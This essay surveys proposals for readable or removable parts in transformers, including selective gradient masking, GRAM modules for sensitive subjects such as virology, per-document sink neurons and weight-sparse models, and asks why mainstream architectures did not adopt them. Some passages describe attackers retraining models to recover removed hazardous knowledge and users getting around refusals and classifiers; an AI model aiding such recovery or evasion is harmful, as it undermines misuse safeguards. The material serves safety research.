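They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way and then adjusted the remaining weights. The decomposed model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model of the same design trained from scratch with OpenAI's method and the same number of nonzero weights. The process used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were about equally small on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely affected its performance, while removing the decomposed model's circuits still hurt its performance.

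This is a large saving, but it doesn't count the training of the original GPT-2. Only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. They warn against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made attention sparse instead of the weights. They fine-tuned existing models so that each attention head read from far fewer earlier tokens. In OLMo-7B, only 0.44% of the links between tokens stayed active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. They describe this as keeping the original performance, but closing the gap would take about 42% more training compute under the Kaplan scaling law, which assumes no minimum loss. Circuits for particular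 tasks had up to 100 times fewer links between components.

That penalty is far smaller than OpenAI's, and the method works on a model with billions of parameters. But it removes links between tokens, not weights, so it adds no pressure for each MLP neuron to have a single meaning. Barez and colleagues still list the compute requirement and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as open problems for training sparse weights from scratch.

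## December 2025 to July 2026: Removable modules built in during pretraining

A model trained with the original form of gradient routing was about as good at general text as one trained with a fifth of the compute. Two later designs reduced that shortfall to a few per cent in small models. Data filtering is a much simpler alternative to both.

The LessWrong post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) argues that a filter misses some dangerous documents, whereas a routed model may absorb their contents into its removable part. Each filtered model also has to be trained separately, so a developer who wanted every combination of four sensitive subjects would have to train 16 models. With routing, they could train one model and switch off different modules for different users.

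A commenter doubted the first argument because they expected gradients flowing back through the designated weights to train earlier layers on the same material. They estimated a roughly 63% chance that the network would still learn the unwanted behaviour to a significant degree, and thought that experiments of a practical size could settle the question. Two teams have since run relevant experiments.

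### Selective gradient masking

Igor Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its Fellows Program, introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering* in December 2025. Their main concern was imperfect labels. They cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filtering with it would remove over 8% of the training data.

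SGTM reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every block for the subject the developer wants to remove. All other weights are general. The label on each text determines which weights take part in predicting it and which can learn from it:

| Text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Removable only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
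| Labelled as general | General only | General only |

The last rule trains the model to work without its removable weights, so setting them to zero at the end should do little damage. The developer needs to label only some of the general text.

SGTM also masks the gradients of individual weights instead of the gradient at a neuron's activation. It computes every gradient as usual, then discards those of the general weights if the text is labelled as unwanted.

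Suppose a removable weight f in an early layer feeds a general neuron with input weight a and output weight b, so the prediction is f · a · b. All three weights are 1, the right answer is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. In ordinary training, the gradient for each weight is −1. If the text is labelled as biology, training should update only f.

| Weight | Ordinary gradient | Mask on the neuron's activation | Mask on the general weights |
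|---|---|---|---|
| f (removable) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| a (general) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| b (general) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The activation mask has the wrong effect on two of the three weights. It stops f from learning, because the gradient for f has to pass back through the general neuron. It also lets biology text change b, which comes after the mask. In a real network, f would still receive some gradient by other routes, such as the residual stream, but its total gradient would be distorted. The original method also left some layers unmasked, while SGTM masks them all.

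### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's classifier gave each article only one topic, so some biology remained in articles on other topics. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each block, and labelled 10% of the other articles as general.

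The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To convert losses into compute, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a scaling law to each group of topics. The table shows the results as compute ratios, where 1 matches an ordinary model.

| Text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
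|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| General topics | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The researchers report SGTM's shortfall on general topics as 5% in some places and 6% in others, even within the same appendix. Both figures could describe the same result, because a model that falls 5.4% short needs 5.7% more compute to catch up.

This is a large improvement on the original method, but a developer who has already decided to remove biology would compare SGTM with a filtered model. By these figures, SGTM would need about 16% more compute than the weak filter to do equally well on general topics, and 21% more than the strict filter. The filtered models beat the ordinary model because they used the time saved to train on other text. The weak filter made room for only about 4% more of that text but gained 10%, so either learning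 biology takes capacity away from other subjects or these percentages are uncertain by several points.

In exchange, SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. The model also lost a lot of ability in neighbouring subjects, though less than with the strict filter, so the penalty is larger than 5% for users who care about medicine or chemistry. Removing military topics instead gave much the same results.

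The removal was hard to reverse. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million biology tokens to match the ordinary model, while a model treated with RMU after training needed only 13 million. Some of SGTM's removal may still have been superficial, because the SGTM model at first relearned faster than a weakly filtered model that started out equally good at general text, although the two later converged.

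In this form, SGTM is much better suited to removing a subject for everyone than to controlling who has access to it. Before deletion, the model's compute ratio on biology was only 0.15, so even the complete model would serve biologists worse than an ordinary one. The team also tested a looser version that reserved more neurons and let some general weights learn from biology. Before deletion, its ratio on biology was 0.70, with no measurable penalty on general topics. After deletion, the biology ratio fell to 0.12.

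### Missing labels and evidence for absorption

For a more controlled test of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They knew every story's language, so they could choose how many labels to hide.

When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. But its final loss on English was about what a model trained with 99% of the Spanish filtered out had reached after 80% of its training. The SGTM model would need roughly 25% more compute to match the filtered model's final loss.

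The team then measured leakage, the share of unlabelled Spanish that ends up in the general weights. They trained ordinary models on all of the English and varying amounts of Spanish to find how much Spanish a model needs to reach a given loss. With 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the SGTM model was as good at Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was therefore about 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses.

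In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish data was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in the smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters, even though the removable weights made up a larger share of those models. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but the range of sizes is narrow and all of the models are tiny.

The leakage figures may also be too optimistic. Deleting weights can make a model assign very low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model still knows the language. The researchers corrected for this in the main comparisons by adjusting one number per vocabulary token, but not in the leakage measurements. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words.

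The low leakage is evidence against the commenter's prediction. SGTM's mask stops labelled text from updating earlier general layers, but unlabelled text can still change every weight. Knowledge could therefore have spread as the commenter described, but little of it seems to have.

Absorption would explain this. To look for it directly, the team turned off all masking in a model trained with complete labels and measured the gradients each text produced in each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the removable weights, and English text in the general ones.

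The evidence is incomplete because the general weights still received substantial gradients from Spanish text, only slightly weaker than those from English. The researchers suggest that the gradients' direction may matter as well as their size. The test used a model that had already specialised, so it also doesn't show how much Spanish the general weights might absorb early in training, before the removable weights become useful.

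### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

Access control was the aim of Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, who call their removable modules gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). In each block, the ordinary MLP and the modules together output

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the token's vector, E₁ is the ordinary MLP, which they call the core, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. During training, the label on each batch determines the values of m, and afterwards the developer sets them for each user.

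Three settings control the routing:

- The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws on a subject's text, relative to its share of the data.
- The auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch on a sensitive subject also updates the general parameters.
- The core robustness is the probability that a random module is switched on during a batch of general text.

In the team's model with 800 million parameters, virology batches came up three times as often as the amount of virology text would imply. On each one, the core and the virology module both processed every token, and the layer added their outputs, while the other modules stayed off. Training always updated the virology module on these batches, but updated the general parameters, which include the attention layers and embeddings as well as the core, only half the time. On a batch of general text, the core usually ran without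 any module, but one time in five a random module also ran and was updated.

The auxiliary spread is the main difference from SGTM, in which text labelled as unwanted never updates the general weights. In a small model trained on children's stories, raising the spread from 0 to 1 made the model better at predicting both general text and the topics the developer wanted to remove. The compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general text and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics.

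Setting core robustness involves a similar compromise. When it was set to 0, the model did well on general text with its modules off (0.98) but worse with one on (0.87), because the modules had never seen general text. When it was set to 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and its performance without them fell to 0.79.

### Children's stories and sensitive subjects

The team's smallest experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and stories on 48 topics. They gave four topics, including alien encounters, their own modules and treated the other 44 as general text. They compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained on general text alone and four on general text plus one topic each.

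| Method | General text | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Deleting the module left a ratio of 0.77 on removed topics, about the same as the 0.78 left by filtering. A model can predict most of a story about aliens from what it learned from other stories, so deleting the module could hardly be expected to do much better. The last column shows the result after the researchers retrained each model on 128 stories from each removed category. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be uncertain about a subject, lost nearly all of its effect.

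Roland and colleagues then trained the 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, plus much smaller amounts of text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. GRAM performed about as well as the filtered models on general, retained and removed text. With the virology module on, the model's ratio on virology was about 0.98. Turning a module partly on restored part of the ability and left general performance unchanged.

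The four modules, with 49 million parameters each, made the model about a quarter larger to store. With one module on, the model used about 6% more parameters per token. The researchers shortened training to compensate, so the compute ratios already include the extra computation.

They describe GRAM as needing a fifth of the compute of filtering, because filtering takes five training runs to produce the five models in the comparison and GRAM takes one. A developer who wants only one version of a model, with virology removed for everyone, can filter the data and train once, so GRAM would save no compute. GRAM is designed to use the same compute as one ordinary model, but it needs extra memory for the modules and may reduce quality.

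### Scaling to 5 billion parameters

The team repeated the experiment at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with text on the sensitive subjects fixed at 1% of the amount of general text. At each size, they compared GRAM with a model whose training data was filtered to keep only general text and virology. GRAM's results stayed close to the filtered model's throughout, and its general performance was near that of an ordinary model.

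The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, with both filtering and GRAM. The researchers tentatively suggest that small models improve on virology mostly by learning language in general, which they can also learn from other text. Larger models learn more that is specific to virology, so they lose more when it is missing.

The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note in their blog post that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more to a developer worried about whether a model can help with a weapon.

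The larger models also resisted retraining better, but this was partly because the simulated attacker had about half a million tokens on each subject regardless of model size. That was over a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each subject and about 0.2% of the largest model's. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or compute could recover some of the ability, even from a filtered model.

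The results for the two largest sizes, 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, are less certain. The team trained only one model of each kind at these sizes, compared with three at smaller sizes, so there is no estimate of random variation.

The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on. The researchers attribute this to a change in training. Large training runs add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. The researchers think that in the smaller GRAM runs, gradients from general text diluted what the modules learned. They had compensated by showing the model text on the sensitive subjects more often. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra text.

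In a test at 200 million parameters, the fix raised GRAM's ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 on retained subjects and from 0.94 to 0.99 on general text, and left removed subjects almost unchanged. The smaller runs may therefore slightly understate GRAM's quality, and the largest run doesn't simply extend their trend.

### Adapters as a rival

Modules do not have to be present from the start of pretraining. A developer can train a model on filtered text, freeze it, and then train a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix:

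W′ = W + B · A

In the 800-million-parameter model, an MLP matrix had 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10.2 million. The adapter's two thin matrices, with a width of 128, had about 1 million entries in total, or 10% as many. Switching the adapter off restores the filtered model exactly.

In the main comparisons on sensitive subjects, adapters did about as well as GRAM at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. They used the same total compute, offered the same fivefold saving over filtering, and resisted retraining well. They are also simpler, since pretraining involves no routing and the frozen model is never trained on the sensitive text. They did worse than GRAM on general text in the children's stories (0.84 against 0.94), but that gap largely disappeared in the more realistic experiment.

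Roland and colleagues point out that their tests suited adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn from much larger amounts of text. To find out whether the type of module mattered, they swapped adapters and small MLPs in models with 100 million parameters. GRAM worked about equally well with either, and so did training modules after pretraining. The differences between the methods therefore came from when and how the modules learned.

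GRAM did better than adapters in two situations, the first of which was combining subjects. With all four modules on, it performed as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although the team had never trained the modules together. With all four adapters on, performance fell in every category. Four modules that don't interfere with each other give 16 versions of a model, since each can be on or off. If adapters interfere, developers may need to train a separate adapter for each combination.

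The second was missing labels, which the team tested by training models with 400 million parameters on text with half its labels hidden. Filtering and adapter training treated the unlabeled text as general, so the general parameters learned whatever it contained. GRAM processed it with every module on and updated all of them.

| Half of the labels missing | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
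| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | not given | 0.85 |

This is the best evidence that routing can do something filtering can't, and it fits absorption, since the modules had to learn from text on their subjects that wasn't labeled as such. However, GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, and the researchers got good results only after shrinking the core to 95% of the ordinary MLP and each module to 1.25%. The scaling results therefore come from a different version of GRAM.

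The missing labels were also spread at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents unlike its training data, and a module may be least likely to absorb those same documents. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

### One removable part for each document

GRAM has one module for each subject, so it would be impractical for a developer who might have to remove any one of millions of documents, for example after a copyright claim. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) developed a method for removing individual documents at about the same time as GRAM, in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Their models, called NULLs, have a shared set of MLP neurons that is always on and a pool of "sink" neurons. A random number generator seeded with each document's title picks a small set of sink neurons for that document.

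They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Two articles share one or two sinks on average, so every article can have its own combination without the model growing.

Unlike in gradient routing, the shared neurons can learn from every article. Ghosal and colleagues rely on interference to keep single-article facts out of them. If only one article mentions a fact, updates from all the other articles keep disrupting its storage in the shared neurons. Each sink is active for only about 1 article in 80, so the sinks face less disruption and learn the fact first. The error on that fact then disappears, and any trace of it in the shared neurons fades. Facts that appear in many articles stay in the shared neurons.

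To test removal, the researchers replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model then mostly failed on facts found only in the removed article, while its recall of facts that also appeared elsewhere was largely unaffected. A model retrained without the article behaved very similarly. With two methods that unlearn by further training, the model lost the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones. The researchers also report that NULLs matched a standard transformer on general language benchmarks, though at only one model size.

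Switching an article off leaves its facts in the weights, so anyone with the weights and the title could generate the same selection of sinks and recover the facts. Setting those sinks to zero would prevent this, but about 75,000 articles share each sink. Random selection implies that deleting 55 articles this way would zero half of the pool. Permanent deletion therefore seems practical only for a few documents or for large groups that share one set of sinks. The researchers tested one such group, the Harry Potter books, and found that the removal resisted retraining, whereas similar retraining reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than 10 steps.

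Ghosal and colleagues criticise gradient routing for preventing a model from learning jointly across sources. This criticism applies more to SGTM's labelled text than to GRAM, whose general parameters learned from half of the virology batches. Roland and colleagues suggest that restricting how the general parameters are updated may isolate broad abilities better than NULLs would. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same task.

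### Entangled subjects, frontier scale and post-training

Overlapping subjects are still the hardest case for all these methods. SGTM's ratio of 0.62 on medicine, chemistry and the environment suggests how large the damage to neighbouring subjects can be. GRAM's results are less informative about this because its general score averages over web text, code and papers on many subjects, so a loss in immunology alone would barely change it. Removal also doesn't stop a user from pasting virology papers into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering, and recommend using SGTM as one safeguard among several.

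Neither team tested its method on a mixture of experts or at frontier scale. Shilov and colleagues also consider their models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Roland and colleagues describe GRAM as preliminary and say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

They also don't know how GRAM would interact with post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. If developers leave the modules on while the general parameters keep learning, the two could become dependent on each other again. If they turn the modules off, the modules might no longer work well with the general parameters after those have changed.

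Other researchers have since used gradient routing during post-training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments in which removable adapters learn unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning. Its authors believe these experiments, on models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, are the largest so far. The results make routing in larger models look more feasible, but they don't show whether a virology module built in during pretraining could still be removed cleanly after the model had been trained as an assistant.

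## Why the mainstream recipe took up none of them

The standard transformer changed considerably between 2022 and 2026, so developers were willing to alter a design that worked. They adopted changes that improved predictions or saved computation or memory but, as far as the public record shows, none intended to make a model's parts readable or removable.

### What the recipe adopted

Open-weight models give the clearest evidence because their developers publish enough detail to run them. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a community standard with four main features: SwiGLU, RMSNorm, grouped-query attention and rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart tokens are. It gives the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families as examples.

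SwiGLU, a gated activation function, computes two lists of neuron values and multiplies them together, so one list controls how much of the other gets through. RMSNorm is a simpler LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested each separately in a model with 223 million parameters, keeping the parameter and operation counts the same. SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 at about the same speed. RMSNorm lowered it from 1.838 to 1.821 and made training about 5% faster.

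As a model generates text, it stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token, which its attention heads look up. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of these vectors. Zhao and colleagues' own baseline has 32 heads and 8 sets, so it stores a quarter as much as it would with one set per head.

Many developers also adopted the mixture of experts. In Narang and colleagues' test, it lowered the loss to 1.785 with about 5% more operations but nearly three times as many parameters.

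The Chinese developer DeepSeek has changed more, though its V4 models keep the transformer and adjust the mixture of experts only slightly. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the main additions are compressed attention, which handles long texts more efficiently; hyper-connections, which strengthen the connections between layers; and Muon, a different algorithm for updating the weights.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later DeepSeek model that splits its 40 layers into two halves and lets most prompt tokens skip the full computation in the second half. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, of which the model uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The model also shares stored keys and values across layers to save memory.

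Some of these changes make models sparser and save computation, because the model skips most experts and some stored tokens entirely when it processes each token. But they don't limit how many connections each neuron has, the limit that made OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits small.

A few designs are close to counterexamples. DeepSeek's models have shared experts that process every token alongside optional ones, which resembles GRAM's core and modules. However, a learned router selects the optional experts, so nothing ties an expert to a subject that a developer might want to remove. V4.1-Flash does use labels in training, but to balance the load on its experts separately for image and text tokens. Steerling-8B is a complete released model with a concept module, but it comes from a small company and is well below the frontier.

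### What the public record can show

Most of the strongest models are closed, and their developers publish little about their architecture. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that turns a user's text into an answer through a "hidden procedure", which may involve several models and other components. A closed model could therefore contain removable modules without outsiders knowing.

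In July 2026, Roland and colleagues wrote that GRAM had not been applied to Anthropic's production models, which is the clearest denial for any of these designs. For most of the others, the only evidence that they weren't adopted is that nobody has reported using them.

Even published weights would not reveal every design. A new activation function such as SoLU has to appear in the code that runs the model, but selective gradient masking only changes which weights learn from which text. If a developer deleted the reserved neurons before release, the model could look like an ordinary transformer with slightly narrower layers. The record is therefore more reliable for architectural changes than for training methods.

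### The proposals compared

The table gives each design's largest test and its reported penalty. The penalties use different baselines and units, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Proposal | Largest scale tested | Reported penalty | Known production use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters | Equivalent model size within 5% of actual size; under 1% slower | None |
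| Backpack | 170 million parameters | Matches standard models 7–26% smaller | None |
| Concept module | 8 billion parameters | Small by Guide Labs' estimate; no matched baseline at 8 billion | Steerling-8B, released by Guide Labs |
| DEMix | 7 billion parameters in total | Perplexity of 13.8 against 13.6, or 13.4 with experts mixed | None |
| Original gradient routing | 0.7 billion parameters | About fivefold compute in a later test of a smaller model | None |
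| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | None |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million parameters | 5–6% of compute on general topics, much more on neighbouring subjects | None |
| GRAM | 5 billion parameters | Compute ratio of 0.88–0.94 on children's stories, near 1 on realistic text | None; not used in Anthropic's production models as of July 2026 |
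| NULLs | 1 billion parameters | None found on general benchmarks | None |
| Single-neuron linear experts | 4 billion parameters | None at equal operation counts; training time not compared | None |
| Standard mixture of experts | Hundreds of billions of parameters | Better predictions for the same compute, but more memory | Widespread, for efficiency |

GRAM's lower figure of 0.88 comes from an experiment in which Roland and colleagues divided a fifth of the training text among 4 to 20 removable topics. General performance stayed at about 0.88 regardless of the number of topics. In their realistic experiments, sensitive text made up only about 1% of the data.

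Low penalties did not lead to adoption. SoLU and NULLs reported almost none, yet no known production model uses either.

### What developers have said

No frontier model developer appears to have published a decision to reject any of these designs. Most of the available statements are predictions, by the researchers who built the designs, of how others would react.

Elhage and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to adopt changes that significantly hurt performance, but that a small loss might be worth a major gain in interpretability. The OpenAI researchers, including leogao, wrote that weight-sparse models were unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. Roland and colleagues warned that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add "complexity that frontier AI developers may prefer to avoid".

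These predictions are informed, since some of the researchers worked at or with the companies concerned. But they are not evidence of what the people in charge of a particular training run considered. Their reasons have to be inferred from which designs developers adopted.

### The price of 5 per cent and of a hundredfold

Zhao and colleagues report that each of their larger models, still small at 3 billion parameters, took about three days to train on two machines. If each machine had eight accelerators (chips for training neural networks), like the machines used for their smaller models, each run took about 1,150 accelerator-hours.

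A 5% compute penalty would add about 58 accelerator-hours, or less than four hours of running time on the same machines. A hundredfold penalty would make the run last 300 days, and a thousandfold penalty about eight years.

Developers seldom publish the cost of a frontier training run, so this example assumes $100 million. A 5% penalty would add $5 million. A hundredfold penalty would bring the total to $10 billion, and a thousandfold penalty to $100 billion. OpenAI's estimate for weight-sparse models also covers inference, so the developer would pay a similar multiple for every answer.

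Alternatively, the developer could keep the budget fixed and accept a worse model. For a model with a loss of 2.00 nats, wasting 5% of the compute would raise the loss by about 0.005 nats under the Kaplan scaling law, or 0.002 under the law with a floor of 1.76. Both increases are smaller than the 0.01-nat differences that the SoLU team regarded as probably noise, so a developer might not detect the increase in a single comparison.

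Developers do care about gains of around 5%, though. The RMSNorm speedup in Narang and colleagues' test was about that size, so a design with a 5% penalty would cancel it. A company that valued readable or removable parts could easily accept that penalty, but for one that didn't, even 5% would be a reason to reject the design.

Inefficiency is therefore enough to explain why nobody uses weight-sparse transformers for frontier models. It probably also explains why the original gradient routing was rejected, if the fivefold penalty would persist in larger models, but it does not explain why SoLU was rejected.

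### Why a nearly free design still failed

SoLU's performance penalty was close to zero only relative to the GPT-3-like baseline its designers chose. Mainstream models then switched to gated activation functions. In Narang and colleagues' experiments, GeLU, the function SoLU was meant to replace, had a final loss of 1.838, the same as the unmodified model. SwiGLU, a gated function, had a loss 0.049 nats lower, about five times the usual gap between SoLU and its baseline.

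By the SoLU paper's conversion, 0.049 nats is equivalent to about a quarter of model size. This is only a rough guide, because Narang and colleagues used a small model trained to fill gaps in text. But it suggests that a developer who chose SoLU over SwiGLU would have given up a real improvement. A gated version of SoLU might have kept that improvement, but Elhage and colleagues did not report testing one.

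SoLU's benefit was also doubtful, since it nearly vanished at 50 billion parameters and the designers later lost confidence in how they had measured it. By late 2023, a company considering SoLU would have had little reason to think it made a large model understandable. This is the best-supported explanation for why SoLU was not adopted, because it rests on the designers' own reports.

Lack of testing at scale is a weaker explanation. SoLU's largest model used about 50 billion parameters on every token, three times as many as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses to generate each one. The newer model has far more parameters in total, so the comparison shows only that the SoLU experiment was large by one relevant measure.

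Scale is a more serious problem for other readable designs. The penalty for Backpacks seemed to grow with model size, and OpenAI's team had trouble keeping weight-sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Reading the weight-sparse models also takes labour. The team spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits it explained by hand, and it had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

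GRAM's removal of sensitive subjects, by contrast, improved with size relative to an ordinary model, up to 5 billion parameters. A developer could reasonably want a larger test before relying on it, but there is no sign so far that the benefit shrinks.

### How often any modification succeeds

Most proposed changes to the transformer never become standard, whatever their purpose. Narang and colleagues rebuilt dozens of these modifications in one codebase and tested them with the same settings. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were usually small changes, used more parameters or computation, or came from the codebase the team used for its tests.

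The researchers considered whether their own mistakes might explain this. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. The best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182 after the same number of training steps. The researchers concluded that many improvements may depend on details of the code or task they were developed for.

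Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They describe the study as covering 20 modifications, but that count includes the unmodified baseline, so there were 19. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks:

- Six did better than the baseline by more than twice its random variation.
- Seven were too close to the baseline to tell apart.
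- Six did worse by more than twice that variation.

With 19 comparisons, there is about a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significant at the usual 5% level. After correcting for this, only two improvements remained. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Three runs from different random starting points all broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, although gradient sizes had looked normal shortly before.

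The study may be too pessimistic about small gains. All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The team trained that baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run could have made all seven look better than they were. But the differences were more than four times the random variation measured at 1.2 billion parameters.

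The base rate is also of limited use for judging readable designs, because these studies test whether a change improves performance, while a readable design only needs to avoid making it worse. In Zhao and colleagues' smaller models, 13 of the 19 modifications met that lower standard, so changes that don't affect performance are fairly common.

Such a change is still risky, because a change that is harmless in a small model may be harmful in a larger one. HybridNorm, for example, worked with 24 layers and failed with 28. An expected gain in performance could justify that risk for SwiGLU, but SoLU's only benefit was readability, and the evidence for that was weakening.

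Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be a poor guide to ability. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but reduced benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points. This matters for GRAM because Roland and colleagues evaluated it only by cross-entropy loss. The problem was concentrated in changes to attention, and GRAM mainly changes the MLP layers, but a developer would still want benchmark results before using it.

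### Complexity and post-training

Complexity alone doesn't seem to stop developers from changing an architecture. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shares stored vectors across layers and uses one search over earlier tokens to narrow the candidates for later searches. These changes are at least as intrusive as a new activation function, and DeepSeek accepted them because they save memory and computation.

Hyper-connections show even more clearly that a developer that expects a benefit may keep working on an idea that fails in someone else's standard test. Zhao and colleagues found that they lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion, yet DeepSeek put a constrained version in its V4 models. The designs differed in other ways too, since Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified form. They also credit hyper-connections to DeepSeek-V3, but *DeepSeek-V4*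 lists them as a change from V3.

SoLU also required some engineering. Large models divide each MLP layer among several processors, but SoLU's softmax needs a sum over the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues avoided the extra communication between processors by computing a separate softmax on each one's share of the neurons, and saw no substantial effect on performance or readability. Complexity therefore does little to explain why mainstream transformers did not adopt SoLU.

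Fitting into existing training systems is a more plausible obstacle for GRAM. GRAM routes every batch by its label and uses a separate optimiser for the general weights and for each set of modules. Both have to work with the systems that divide a large training run among thousands of chips. A developer that uses a mixture of experts would also have to adapt GRAM to that architecture first.

It is also unknown whether post-training weakens the separation that GRAM creates between modules during pretraining. A company would have to commit to the design before an expensive training run and might discover months later that the modules were no longer cleanly separated. This could explain caution about GRAM, but researchers could reduce the uncertainty by post-training one of the models they already have.

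### Safeguards that leave the architecture alone

Companies already have other ways to limit misuse. In the post announcing GRAM, Roland and colleagues mention training a model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that detect dangerous queries, and restricting who can use which model. None of these methods requires a new kind of pretraining, and a company can change its classifiers or access rules after release.

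Users can get around refusals and classifiers because the model still has the knowledge these safeguards are meant to block, and developers have to retune both for every release. Restricting access to whole models is crude, since a biologist who needs advanced virology would also get every other capability of the stronger model. GRAM addresses that problem, but a developer that thinks its current safeguards are good enough has little reason to accept a new risk in pretraining.

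Sparse autoencoders, data filtering and adapters can also substitute for the particular benefits of the new designs. Roland and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure that matters, including performance, robustness, memory and ease of implementation. Adapters performed about as well as GRAM in their main experiments, so the case for GRAM rests mostly on its ability to combine subjects and cope with missing labels.

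The existence of substitutes explains GRAM's position better than it explains SoLU's early history. Anthropic published SoLU more than a year before its main paper on sparse autoencoders, so developers did not have that alternative at first.

The ability to remove knowledge from a model should be especially valuable for open-weight models, because a developer can't enforce a classifier or restrict access after releasing the weights. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before release, which would let a developer keep the full model for itself and publish a safer version from the same training run.

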